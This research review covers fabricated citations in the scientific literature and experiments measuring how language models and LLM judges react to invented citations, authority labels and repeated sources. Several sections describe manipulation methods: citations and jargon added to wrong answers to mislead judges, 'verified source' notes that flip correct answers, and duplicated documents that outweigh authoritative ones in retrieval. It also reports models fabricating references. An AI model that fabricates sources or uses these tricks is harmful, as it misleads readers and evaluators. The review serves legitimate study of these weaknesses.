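*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, had found them by scanning 4,841 of the accepted papers. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper, yet one published reference named its author as "Firstname Lastname". Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated citations among their genuine ones.

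In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) extracted about 740,000 references from 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at three language processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They searched for the titles in databases and checked the suspicious ones by hand. They confirmed that 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025, had at least one non-existent reference. More than half of these papers came from EMNLP 2025.

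*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) audited about 2.5 million medical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent article in 2023. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and over the opening seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277. Naddaf and Quill's analysis for *Nature* covered about 4,000 publications from five large publishers. A checking tool ranked these by how suspicious they looked, and journalists examined the top 100 by hand and found an invalid reference in 65. If the rate of 65 in about 4,000 held across the 2025 literature, more than 110,000 publications would be affected.

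| Audit | Publications from 2025 | Share with at least one false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 4,841 NeurIPS papers | 1.1% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 10,606 ACL, NAACL and EMNLP papers | 2.6% |
| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 from five large publishers | 1.6% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers | 0.2% |

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the total number of fabricated references without classifying each reference. They looked up the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Some references matched nothing even before language models were widely used, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier rate. They estimated that there were 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trend up to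 August continued to the end of the year.

The two largest audits found very different rates of fabricated references. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues put the rate at 0.27% of references in August 2025, or about one in 370. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* gives Topaz's totals as 4,046 fabricated references out of 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. Topaz's figure covers January 2023 to February 2026, including months when fabrication was rare, but that explains only part of the gap. As Practical Neurology notes, the Topaz audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented article would normally lack, and didn't estimate how many fabrications it missed. Its total is therefore probably far too low. Zhao's estimate could be too high if anything besides language models made references harder to match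 after 2022. Both groups date the sharpest rise to mid-2024, and the direction of the trend is much more certain than the total.

Screening stops some of this material. On arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computing, manuscripts that moderators rejected had about 4.5 times the rate of fabricated references of accepted ones, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations still got through. Light screening can also let through documents that are entirely false, such as preprints about the invented disease bixonimania, which later misled AI systems. Journals also removed few fabricated references from the papers they accepted. In a set of biology preprints, 85.3% of such references remained in the published versions. That figure excludes papers that journals rejected. One editor told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions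 in one month because of fake references.

A false reference weakens the assumption that someone has read the cited work, but it doesn't make the paper's own findings false. Sakai and colleagues stress that the conferences accepted these papers for their contributions, and that authors may have copied errors from a database. A false reference may also lend a claim more prestige than a real one would. Zhao and colleagues report that when the author names on a fabricated reference matched real researchers, those researchers had on average 58.3% more citations than the people credited in comparable genuine references.

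Scholarly databases then pick up the fabricated references. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a conference paper that doesn't exist, and more than one published paper cited it. Zhao and colleagues report that such entries are becoming more common. An author or an automated tool that looks up a fabricated title may therefore find an entry that seems to confirm the paper exists.

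### Identifier hijacking

Ansari calls it "identifier hijacking" when a citation's working link or DOI leads to a different paper from the one described. In one NeurIPS example, a reference to a supposed paper on few-shot learning has a valid preprint number, but that preprint has a different title and authors. In a similar case from Sakai and colleagues, a reference to an article about AI tutors for language learners links to a real paper about how a model encodes text. A reader who clicks the link and sees a scholarly paper may take the reference as confirmed.

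Identifier hijacking was the main fault in four of the 100 citations Ansari examined and a secondary fault in another 29. One person classified the citations. Ansari also reports that every citation combined several kinds of fault, but the coding procedure all but guaranteed this by assigning each one both a main and a secondary category. Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond AI conferences. Naddaf and Quill describe a neuroscientist who found more than 500 papers with DOIs that led nowhere or didn't match the reference.

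Identifier hijacking can happen without any intent to deceive. A language model can attach a valid identifier to an invented title simply because references usually have identifiers. In journal hijacking, the DOI may lead to exactly the paper described, and the deception is about the journal. Comparing the title in a reference with the title registered for its DOI will therefore expose a hijacked identifier, but not a cloned journal.

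Even that comparison misses some errors. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) confirmed that 30 references in computing education research were fabricated, and 17 of them paired a real title with at least some false author names. One had the right title, conference and DOI, but credited three prominent researchers who hadn't written the paper. Zhao and colleagues consider it more common, and harder to detect, for a reference to be correct in every detail but cite a paper that doesn't support the claim.

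### Four kinds of false authority

The imaginary article about a herbal extract that shortens colds could draw false authority from four kinds of source:

- An invented citation. The article cites a clinical trial of the extract that nobody ran or published.
- A real identifier attached to the wrong work. The article describes the same non-existent trial but gives a DOI that opens a genuine paper about dental implants.
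- A real publication that nobody properly reviewed. The trial report exists and its DOI leads to it, but it appeared in a predatory or hijacked journal. A preprint belongs here too if the article presents it as reviewed work.
- A real publication since retracted. A proper journal reviewed and published the trial, then withdrew it because of an error or misconduct.

An invented citation refers to a paper that doesn't exist, so it can influence a model only by making the claim beside it look supported. An unreviewed or retracted publication has a full text that search systems can retrieve and developers can include in training data.

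Retracted work is the hardest of these to recognise from its markers, because those markers were all genuine when it was published. The DOI still works, and the citation count can keep rising. Retraction Watch's database contained more than 50,000 retractions in December 2024 (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2024) and more than 63,000 by January 2026 (Retraction Watch, 2026). Both language models and medical researchers draw on retracted papers. Xu and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2025) identified 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from trials since retracted. Removing those trials changed whether the result was statistically significant in about 16% of the analyses they recalculated.

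## What a citation does to a model's verdict on a claim or an answer

Some researchers measure the effect of an invented citation by showing a model the same claim with and without one and comparing the replies. Others add citations to an answer and ask a model to grade it. Citations seem more persuasive in most of the grading tests, but in the best-controlled test of single claims, they often made models more doubtful.

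### Invented citations on false claims

*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) presents FalseCite, a dataset of about 82,000 false claims. About 47,000 are short statements on popular culture, politics and history from FEVER, a standard collection of true and false claims. The rest pair a question from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, with a wrong answer. One pairs "What is water falling from the sky called?" with "erosion".

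Each citation consists of a phrase such as "According to" and the name of a source, such as Nature, the World Health Organization or PopCulture.com, with no author, title or date. Mao and colleagues first paired claims and citations at random, so a claim about a pop group might cite The Lancet. They then used software that compares meanings to match each claim with the closest citation, which paired a claim about the Backstreet Boys with PopCulture.com. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the replies.

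| Model | Errors with no citation | Errors with a random citation | Errors with a matched citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

GPT-4o-mini made the fewest errors without citations, but its errors increased by far the most when citations were added. Given only the claim that a Canadian film-maker created Darth Vader, it replied that George Lucas is American, but it called him Canadian when the same claim began "Analysts from Associated Press conclude that".

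Two features of the results make it less certain that examples like this show plain deference. If the models were weighing sources by relevance, a matched citation should have persuaded them more than a random one, yet it did less harm in all three models. The grading also seems to have been inconsistent. GPT-4.1 could not check whether a source had published anything, so Mao and colleagues told it to go by the claim. But they count as a hallucination a reply in which GPT-4o-mini correctly called falling water "precipitation" and suggested that someone had misinterpreted the WHO's data. Their reason is that the reply assumes the data exist. They did not count Falcon-7B's reply that, according to the WHO, Led Zeppelin was a rock band. A reply to an uncited claim can't make an error about a source, so some of the increase may come from replies that got the facts right and only accepted the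 attribution. GPT-4.1 was also right only 75% of the time on a separate test of spotting hallucinations.

A larger problem is that every claim in FalseCite is false. A citation could increase errors on false claims either by making a model more likely to accept the claims or by confusing it with irrelevant text. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing true claims as well.

| Effect of the citation | Errors on true claims | Errors on false claims |
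|---|---|---|
| The model accepts claims more readily | Fall | Rise |
| The model accepts claims less readily | Rise | Fall |
| The model becomes worse at telling true from false | Rise | Rise |

### Adding true claims

Khurana and colleagues built their benchmark, the citation AuthorityBench, from 110,282 claims in four existing datasets on general knowledge, science, law and medicine. (A different benchmark from 2026 is also called AuthorityBench.) They combined true and false claims with real and invented citations, which gave 220,564 prompts, about 55,000 for each combination. They also tested the claims without a citation. The general-knowledge and science claims come from FEVER and SciQ, which Mao and colleagues also used.

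These citations look more scholarly than those in FalseCite. Each has an author's surname, a venue and a year. The 40 templates place the citation before, within or after the claim. The invented citations use 480 venues in four tiers of prestige. Three small models answered the full set of prompts, and four others answered a balanced sample of 15,000. Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, then graded each reply as a hallucination or not, with access to the correct label.

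| Model | True claims, no citation: errors | True claims, invented citation: errors | False claims, no citation: errors | Change on false claims with an invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% | Fell by 13.9 points |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% | Fell by 6.5 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% | Rose |
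| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% | No clear change |

Khurana and colleagues report that an invented citation raised errors on true claims in all seven models, from 3.2 points for DeepSeek to 22.3 for Llama. (For the three small models, the reported increases are up to a point lower than the differences between the rates in the table.) Real citations also raised these errors in six of the models, by up to 15.6 points in GPT 5.4 mini. Larger and more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

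Citations reduced errors on false claims in Llama, Claude and GPT, but increased them by up to 4.6 points in the two Gemma models and Phi-4. Khurana and colleagues' main finding, that citations increase hallucination in all seven models, averages results for true and false claims. For Llama and Claude, that average combines a large rise in errors on true claims with a smaller fall on false ones. Khurana and colleagues also say that true claims with invented citations produced the most errors in every model, but in their own figures Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek made more errors on false claims with no citation.

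The effect varied a good deal by subject. With an invented citation, Llama and Claude each made errors on about 77% of true general-knowledge claims, while legal claims usually showed the smallest effects. The citation's form also mattered. Opening with "According to" and the source was among the two most harmful forms in five of the seven models, and a bare surname and year was the least harmful in six. All of FalseCite's citations use the first form, which may partly explain its large effects. This form also changes the statement itself, because a model can read "According to Nature, X" as a claim about what Nature published.

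The prestige of the venue made no consistent difference. Error rates for the four tiers differed by 0.5 to 3.7 points within each model, and they did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. Khurana and colleagues conclude that an invented citation to an obscure journal has the same effect as one to Nature. The region suggested by an author's surname also made little difference, and older citations were at most slightly more disruptive than recent ones. If the models were deferring to authority, a more prestigious journal should have a larger effect, as it does when models choose among papers.

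### More suspicion or more trust

The citations in Khurana and colleagues' prompts support the claims they accompany, so a model that deferred to them would accept true claims more often. These models accepted true claims less often, which doesn't fit the paper's description of the errors as a failure of reasoning "under authority pressure". When discussing false claims, Khurana and colleagues suggest that a citation makes some models examine a claim more carefully, which is closer to what the results on true claims show.

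Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, can separate a change in ability from a change in caution. Let H be the share of true claims that a model accepts and F the share of false claims that it accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first quantity, d′, measures how well the model tells true claims from false ones, and it is zero for a model that accepts both equally often. The second, c, measures how high the model sets its threshold for accepting a claim. It is zero when the model errs equally often on true and false claims, and it rises as the model becomes harder to convince.

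The figures below are a new calculation from error rates published by Khurana and colleagues, who don't do this analysis. The calculation assumes that every error is a wrong verdict on the claim.

| Model and condition | True claims accepted (H) | False claims accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no citation | 67.9% | 17.0% | 1.42 | 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, invented citation | 52.9% | 10.5% | 1.33 | 0.59 |
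| Llama 3.1 8B, no citation | 79.2% | 39.9% | 1.07 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, invented citation | 56.2% | 26.0% | 0.80 | 0.24 |

An invented citation barely changes Claude's ability to tell true claims from false ones, but it substantially raises Claude's threshold for accepting a claim. Llama loses some of that ability, but the larger change is again in the threshold. It leans towards accepting claims without a citation and rejecting claims with one. The citation therefore makes both models less likely to accept a claim, which is the opposite of over-trust. GPT 5.4 mini also makes more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones. The Gemma models and Phi-4 make more errors on both, so they become worse at telling true from false. No model makes fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones, the pattern that would indicate greater trust.

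The calculation assumes that Claude's 6.5-point fall is measured from its error rate on uncited false claims. Khurana and colleagues sometimes measure changes from a model's overall error rate instead. If they did so here, Claude would have accepted 18.1% of false claims with an invented citation, which would put d′ at 0.98 and c at 0.42. Its ability to tell true claims from false ones would have become clearly worse, but its threshold for accepting claims would still have risen. The first interpretation is more likely, because the second would mean that invented citations lowered Gemma 3 4B's average error rate, contrary to the headline finding.

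A more serious doubt concerns what counted as an error. Suppose a model reads a true claim with an invented citation and replies that it can't find the source and so can't confirm the claim. A grader told that the claim is true, and given only two labels, might call this sensible reply a hallucination. If the claim were false, the same reply would probably pass. Replies that question the citation could therefore produce the pattern in Claude, Llama and GPT even if the models' verdicts on the claims stayed the same. Khurana and colleagues don't say how Qwen3-8B scored such replies. They had two researchers label 1,500 replies by hand and report 90.7% agreement between annotators. That supports the larger effects, but an effect of three or four points, as in DeepSeek and Gemma 3 4B, could come from citations making replies slightly harder to grade.

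Doubt would often have been reasonable even when the citation was real. Wikipedia claims don't come with academic references, so Khurana and colleagues gave the general-knowledge claims real citations from the other three subjects, which they flag as mismatched. A true statement about a film might therefore cite a genuine medical paper. Errors were most common on these general-knowledge claims. Across the whole benchmark, half of the citations come from a different subject than the claim. DeepSeek made errors on 7% of legal claims with a citation from law and 36% of those with a citation from another subject. In ordinary text, an unrelated reference is a bad sign, and probably a worse one now that more references are fabricated. A model that becomes wary of such a sentence may be responding correctly to the odds outside the benchmark, although within it the citation has no bearing on whether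 the claim is true.

A source can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with a passage of evidence that contained the right answer. In one comparison, the passage came from a reputable source or an anonymous online post. In others, they varied how detailed or recent the evidence was, or whether it came from an experiment. Overall, the models stated higher confidence when the evidence was stronger. But in the tests where they stated their confidence, their answers were more accurate with the less credible source. The probabilities the models assigned to their words also did not rise with the strength of the evidence, so whether a credible source raises a model's "belief" may depend on how belief is measured.

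### Citations and the model as judge

An LLM judge usually sees two answers and has to choose one. If citations lowered its trust in an answer, it should tend to choose the answer without a citation.

An early study by Chen and colleagues (2024) found the reverse. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) write in *Style Outweighs Substance* that it indicated judges accept references as evidence of quality whether or not they are relevant or useful. Ye and colleagues then tested six judges on 150 pairs of answers, adding an invented citation to one answer in each pair. Judges don't always repeat their verdicts, so Ye and colleagues also measured how often each judge gave the same verdict on an unchanged pair.

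| Judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Same verdict, invented citation added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 points |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 points |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 points |
| Claude-3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 point |

The last column gives the best estimate of the citation's effect. The effect is large for ChatGPT, but almost all of GPT-4-Turbo's changed verdicts would probably have changed anyway. With only 150 pairs, the difference for Claude-3.5 could also be chance. Invented books and quotations changed the judges' verdicts more often than invented web links did. These rates count changes in either direction, so they don't show that judges came to prefer the cited answer, but Ye and colleagues describe judges that gave the citations as a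 reason for their choice. The two answers in these pairs were often close in quality, so a citation could more easily change the verdict.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, provide the strongest evidence of over-trust, because their questions have known answers. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and had a language model add invented citations and academic jargon to the wrong answers. For example, a wrong answer about charging a phone past 100% became "In their 2021 paper, Sokolov et al. documented that phones die". They then had models judge between the right answer and the altered wrong one, with instructions to focus on factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

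The paper gives no result for the same answers without citations, so these figures alone don't show how many of the errors the citations caused. A second test in the paper, also on TruthfulQA questions, helps with this. Yin and colleagues rewrote the wrong answers to sound completely certain and the right ones to sound unsure, with no citations on either.

| Judge | Accuracy when the wrong answer sounds certain | Accuracy when the wrong answer has invented citations |
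|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% |

The judges could evidently answer most of the questions correctly, and a confident tone rarely misled them, but invented citations and scholarly language did far more often. This is similar to the citation supporting the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8, because the judge could assess the claim from its content and the citation still seems to have changed its choice.

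Some of the gap may have other causes. The rewriting also made the right answers more casual, so a judge might have been marking down their tone. One of them denied any link between the MMR vaccine and autism but ended with "not totally sure though". The question in that example is also flawed, because it asks what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism "confirmed". The supposedly wrong answer is that Wakefield documented a link in a 1998 Lancet paper. That paper is real, though since retracted, and the answer fairly describes what it claimed. Yin and colleagues checked 50 of the rewritten examples by hand and judged that they read naturally and kept their original factual content, but this would not have caught a badly worded question.

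A label that says who wrote an answer can also influence a judge. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. When they labelled the first answer as the work of a human expert and the second as coming from an unknown source, GPT-4o chose the first 62% of the time. When they swapped the labels, it chose the first 44% of the time. With "human" in place of "human expert", the difference shrank from 18 percentage points to 7. Dates had a larger effect than the expert label. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped.

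GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other judge in the experiment, explained their choices in terms of clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label. A judge's explanations may therefore not reveal that a marker influenced its choice. The judges in Ye and colleagues' examples, by contrast, openly praised citations. A citation is part of the answer, so a judge can present it as a merit, whereas a label is only information about the answer. But the experiment doesn't show that an 18-point effect is too large. An expert's answer is more likely to be correct, nothing indicated to the judge that the label was false, and there was no independent measure of which answer was better.

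### Why one judge marked references down

Feuer and colleagues tried to exploit the bias that Chen and colleagues had reported, and failed. They took a small Llama model's answers to the user requests in Arena-Hard-Auto, added references, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the answers with those of another model. They first put real, reputable references on the same general topic at the end of each answer, which lowered the Llama model's score by 49%. They then tried spreading five to seven more specific references through the text in a formal academic style, which lowered it by 48%. GPT-4o-mini's output often described the references as "unnecessary" and listed them as a reason for a lower mark. In a separate test on another model's answers, changing an important fact in each answer lowered the score by only 13%.

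Feuer and colleagues' results probably differ from the other studies' largely because their judge had a different task. It was choosing the more useful reply to a request, such as one for help with building a chatbot, and a reading list adds little to that. Yin and colleagues' judge had to decide which of two statements was true, and a citation could at least be evidence on that question. The relevance of the citations may matter too. In Yin and colleagues' test, each citation supported the exact claim in dispute. The references in Feuer and colleagues' second attempt fitted GPT-4's answers to the same requests, so they might not have supported anything in the answers they appeared in.

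How relevant the citations were could also explain why they made Claude Haiku 4.5 more suspicious in AuthorityBench but seem to have misled Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge. Yin and colleagues had a language model tailor citations to each question, while half of those in AuthorityBench came from the wrong subject. But FalseCite does not support this idea, since its matched citations did slightly less harm than its random ones. A better test would add a relevant invented citation to the right answer in some trials and to the wrong answer in others, leaving the wording otherwise unchanged. If citations persuade a judge, its accuracy should rise in the first case and fall in the second.

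All the models in these experiments came out before mid-2026. It is hard to predict from the results how newer models would behave, because more capable models did better in Yin and colleagues' test but not consistently in AuthorityBench.

### False claims in clinical notes

A document can also look authoritative because of its style, without citing anything. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical misinformation in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* gives a detailed account of the study, which put 20 models through more than 3.4 million prompts. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the lead researchers' own institution, gives the smaller figures of nine models and more than a million prompts, but the University of Nebraska Medical Center also reports 20 and 3.4 million.)

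The false claims appeared in three kinds of text. Physicians inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of the real hospital discharge notes, for instance that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk. They also selected 140 health myths from social media and wrote and validated 300 short clinical scenarios. The models had to detect whether each text contained incorrect or fabricated medical information. With a neutral prompt, they accepted the false claim nearly a third of the time overall, but almost half the time for discharge notes and much less often for social media posts.

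Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes this to the source's apparent authority. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, told Mount Sinai that how a claim is written affects models more than whether it is correct. The comparison can't establish either point, because the settings contained different claims. The social media myths included one about putting garlic in the rectum, and many web pages have probably debunked myths like these. The invented recommendations in the discharge notes were new and often mild, and each was a single sentence in a long, otherwise genuine document. Physicians also wrote the clinical scenarios, yet models seldom accepted the false claims in them, so a clinical style can't be the whole explanation.

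In a better comparison within the study, Omar and colleagues kept each claim the same but rewrote the prompt with ten kinds of fallacious reasoning. Most kinds made the models less likely to accept the claim or had no significant effect. Saying that many people believed the claim reduced acceptance to about one in eight. An appeal to authority was one of only two kinds that increased acceptance overall, and it did so for discharge notes and clinical scenarios but made no real difference for social media posts. This is modest evidence that an expert's endorsement makes models more credulous about medical claims, at least in clinical settings.

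As in FalseCite, though, every text contained a false claim, so the study can't show whether the prompts that reduced acceptance improved the models' judgement or only made them more likely to reject any claim, including sound medical advice. Larger models did seem to do better. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted fewer than 25%. One model appeared to accept hardly any, but only because it declined to answer in the required format.

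## Which document a model believes when its sources disagree

When a search returns documents that contradict one another, a model that has to give one answer must choose which document to follow. Researchers have studied this choice mostly by changing a document's publisher or author, and much less by changing its references or journal.

### Real web pages that disagree

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for real web pages supporting each answer. From each page they kept the passage that best matched the question, about 365 words on average, and left out the page's address, date and headings.

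They then gave a model two passages that disagreed and told it to answer from those passages alone. They paired each passage with at least five others and showed each pair in both orders, because a passage's position often affects whether a model favours it. A passage's win rate is the percentage of its trials in which the model gave the answer the passage supports. For example, a passage paired with six others appears in 12 trials, and if the model gives the passage's answer in nine of them, its win rate is 75%.

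In four of the five models, passages closer in meaning to the question won more often. The exception was GPT-4, for which there were only 38 passages to analyse. Readability and vocabulary size made no difference. To find out what caused a passage to win, Wan and colleagues made ten kinds of edits to the passages that argued for "yes", using an early Claude model for most of them.

| Edits to style | Edits to relevance |
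|---|---|
| Add references to scientific sources | Begin by saying that the text is about the question, and quote the question |
| Add six sentences on the general topic that don't help to answer the question | Add sentences with keywords from the question |
| Add the name and phone number of an invented author | Add one sentence that makes the passage's answer obvious |
| Make the text sound more confident | Rewrite the text to emphasise whatever answers the question |
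| Use more technical language | |
| Make the text sound more objective | |

For comparison, they also added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of each passage. The edits to relevance raised win rates substantially, while the edits to style, including the scientific references, had a neutral or negative effect.

The evidence on relevance is stronger than the evidence on references. Quoting the question at the top of a passage adds no support for its claims, so it shouldn't have helped as much as it did. But to add references, the Claude model had to rewrite the whole passage, and it may have blurred or dropped details. Adding "Thanks for reading!" left the passage intact, so it doesn't control for this. The references could have helped a little while the rewriting did some harm.

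Wan and colleagues conclude that models ignore features that people find important, but they relied on earlier studies of people and didn't test any themselves. Citations raised people's belief only slightly in Putnam and Phelps's experiments, so the difference between models and people may be smaller than it seems. Relying on relevance can also be sensible. For example, when the question is whether coral snakes live in Africa, one passage lists the continents where Old World and New World species live, and the other describes where coral snakes live in the southern United States. The passages don't contradict each other, and only the first answers the question.

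### Invented sources for invented facts

Schuster and colleagues designed their experiment so that neither relevance nor style could decide the outcome. They described 373 fictional people, places, organisations and other entities in plain tables, one for each entity. They then made copies that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, which gave them 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables. Because the entities were fictional, neither table in a pair was correct. Without source names, each model chose the altered detail about half the time.

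The sources were also fictional. They included government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. The 13 models were all open-weight, which means that anyone can download them. This let the researchers read the exact probability that a model gave to each answer. Their measure is

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

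where P(A) is the probability of answer A, scaled so that A and B add up to 100%. A positive result means that A's source carries more weight with the model than B's.

Suppose that two tables disagree about the birthday of a fictional woman called Sarah Kim. One gives 1986 and the other 1987. Without sources, a model gives 1986 a probability of 60% when that table comes first and 40% when it comes second, because it favours whatever comes first. The researchers then attribute the 1986 table to the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the 1987 table to a social media user. (The probabilities in this example are illustrative.)

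| Position of the 1986 table | P(1986), no sources | P(1986), sources named | Source preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 74% | +14 points |
| Second | 40% | 58% | +18 points |
| Average | 50% | 66% | +16 points |

The subtraction removes the effect of the model's bias toward the first table. It also detects changes that a flip rate would miss, such as the one in the first row, where the answer is "1986" with or without the sources.

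All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one marked "No source available". Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Overall, government agencies ranked first, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users. This order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions, and most models kept to it even when they could reply that the question couldn't be answered.

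Models prefer a table with a named source partly because the other table is labelled "No source available", which is close to a warning. When the researchers left that table unlabelled and stopped mentioning sources in the instructions, almost all the models still favoured tables attributed to institutions, but less strongly. Naming an individual as the source no longer had a consistent effect.

The preferences can also be small. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, a government agency gained 29.6 points against "No source available" but only 3.4 points against a social media user. Starting from 50%, that means the model gives the agency about a 53% chance of being right. Most people would trust a civil registry far more than that for something like a date of birth, so the model may be trusting the better source too little.

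All the models also tended to side with newspapers that had a larger circulation and social media users who had more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, so the models weren't simply drawn to big numbers. Citation counts also indicate popularity and might have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't include them.

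Academic titles had only a weak effect. Most models were slightly more likely to trust a table from "Prof. Evan Mason" than one from "Mr. Jared Baker". A professor has no special knowledge of a stranger's date of birth or a company's headquarters, so a weak effect may be appropriate. The result doesn't show how much a title would matter for a claim in the professor's own field.

A model's stated preference between sources doesn't always match its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues also asked each of the 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, across 15 comparisons. In 139 of these 195 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but significantly stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction.

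### When repetition outweighs the source

In the same study, repeating a table could outweigh the authority of its source. The researchers set one government table against a conflicting answer from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| Social media side | Average change in preference | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
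| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points | Government |

Independent agreement between two users is some evidence that they are right. A second copy of one user's table adds none, because it would be there whether or not the user was right (in Bayesian terms, its likelihood ratio is 1). The 30-point change is therefore unwarranted, however reliable agencies and social media users are. One table naming both users gives the same evidence as a separate table for each, but it had less than a fifth of the effect. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of users behind it.

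Telling models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not fully restore the original preference. Further training of one small model worked better. A model in a retrieval system could therefore favor a weak source because it appears several times. If the false article about the herbal extract appeared on a preprint server, in a hijacked journal and on a site that copies papers, a search might fetch all three versions alongside one honest review.

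Genuine research can cause a similar problem, because a single clinical trial often produces several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models checking medical claims give too much credit to evidence from the same trial. In one condition, the prompt includes an instruction to group the papers by trial and not count them as independent studies.

### The missing test of journals and DOIs

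The sources in these conflicts were never journals, and none of the tables had a DOI. No published experiment appears to have given a model two contradictory documents and changed only the journal name or the DOI. None of the closest tests used contradictory documents. Khurana and colleagues attached venues of varying prestige to single claims and found no consistent effect. Jinadu and colleagues varied the metadata of papers that didn't contradict one another. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) did the same, and had a model pick one of two papers for a reading list.

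Kumar and Chopra tested conflicts between a source and a model's existing knowledge. They asked trivia questions and added a note that attributed a different answer to "the verified source". In seven of eight models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right. It had the most effect when it sounded most authoritative, and less when its wording was hedged. The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers than without the note.

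These figures include only questions that the model had answered correctly, so following the source could only do harm. This makes them weaker evidence of over-trust than they may seem, because a model that accepts corrections from a source that appears verified would also fix some of its own mistakes. But the note names no source and gives no reason to think that anyone verified anything, and anyone could easily add the word "verified" to a false claim.

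### Labels that say who wrote a document

Naming a document's author can change which document a model credits, even if it hardly changes the answer. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) gave three models a question and ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models had to answer and cite the documents they used. The researchers labeled each document as written by a human or by a language model, and could swap the labels.

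In the cleanest comparison, people had written all ten documents and only the labels changed. The table shows results for 500 questions people typed into Google.

| Model | Cites the right document, labelled human | Cites the right document, labelled AI | Answers correctly, right document labelled human | Answers correctly, right document labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 71.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
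| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 69.6% | 80.8% | 78.4% |
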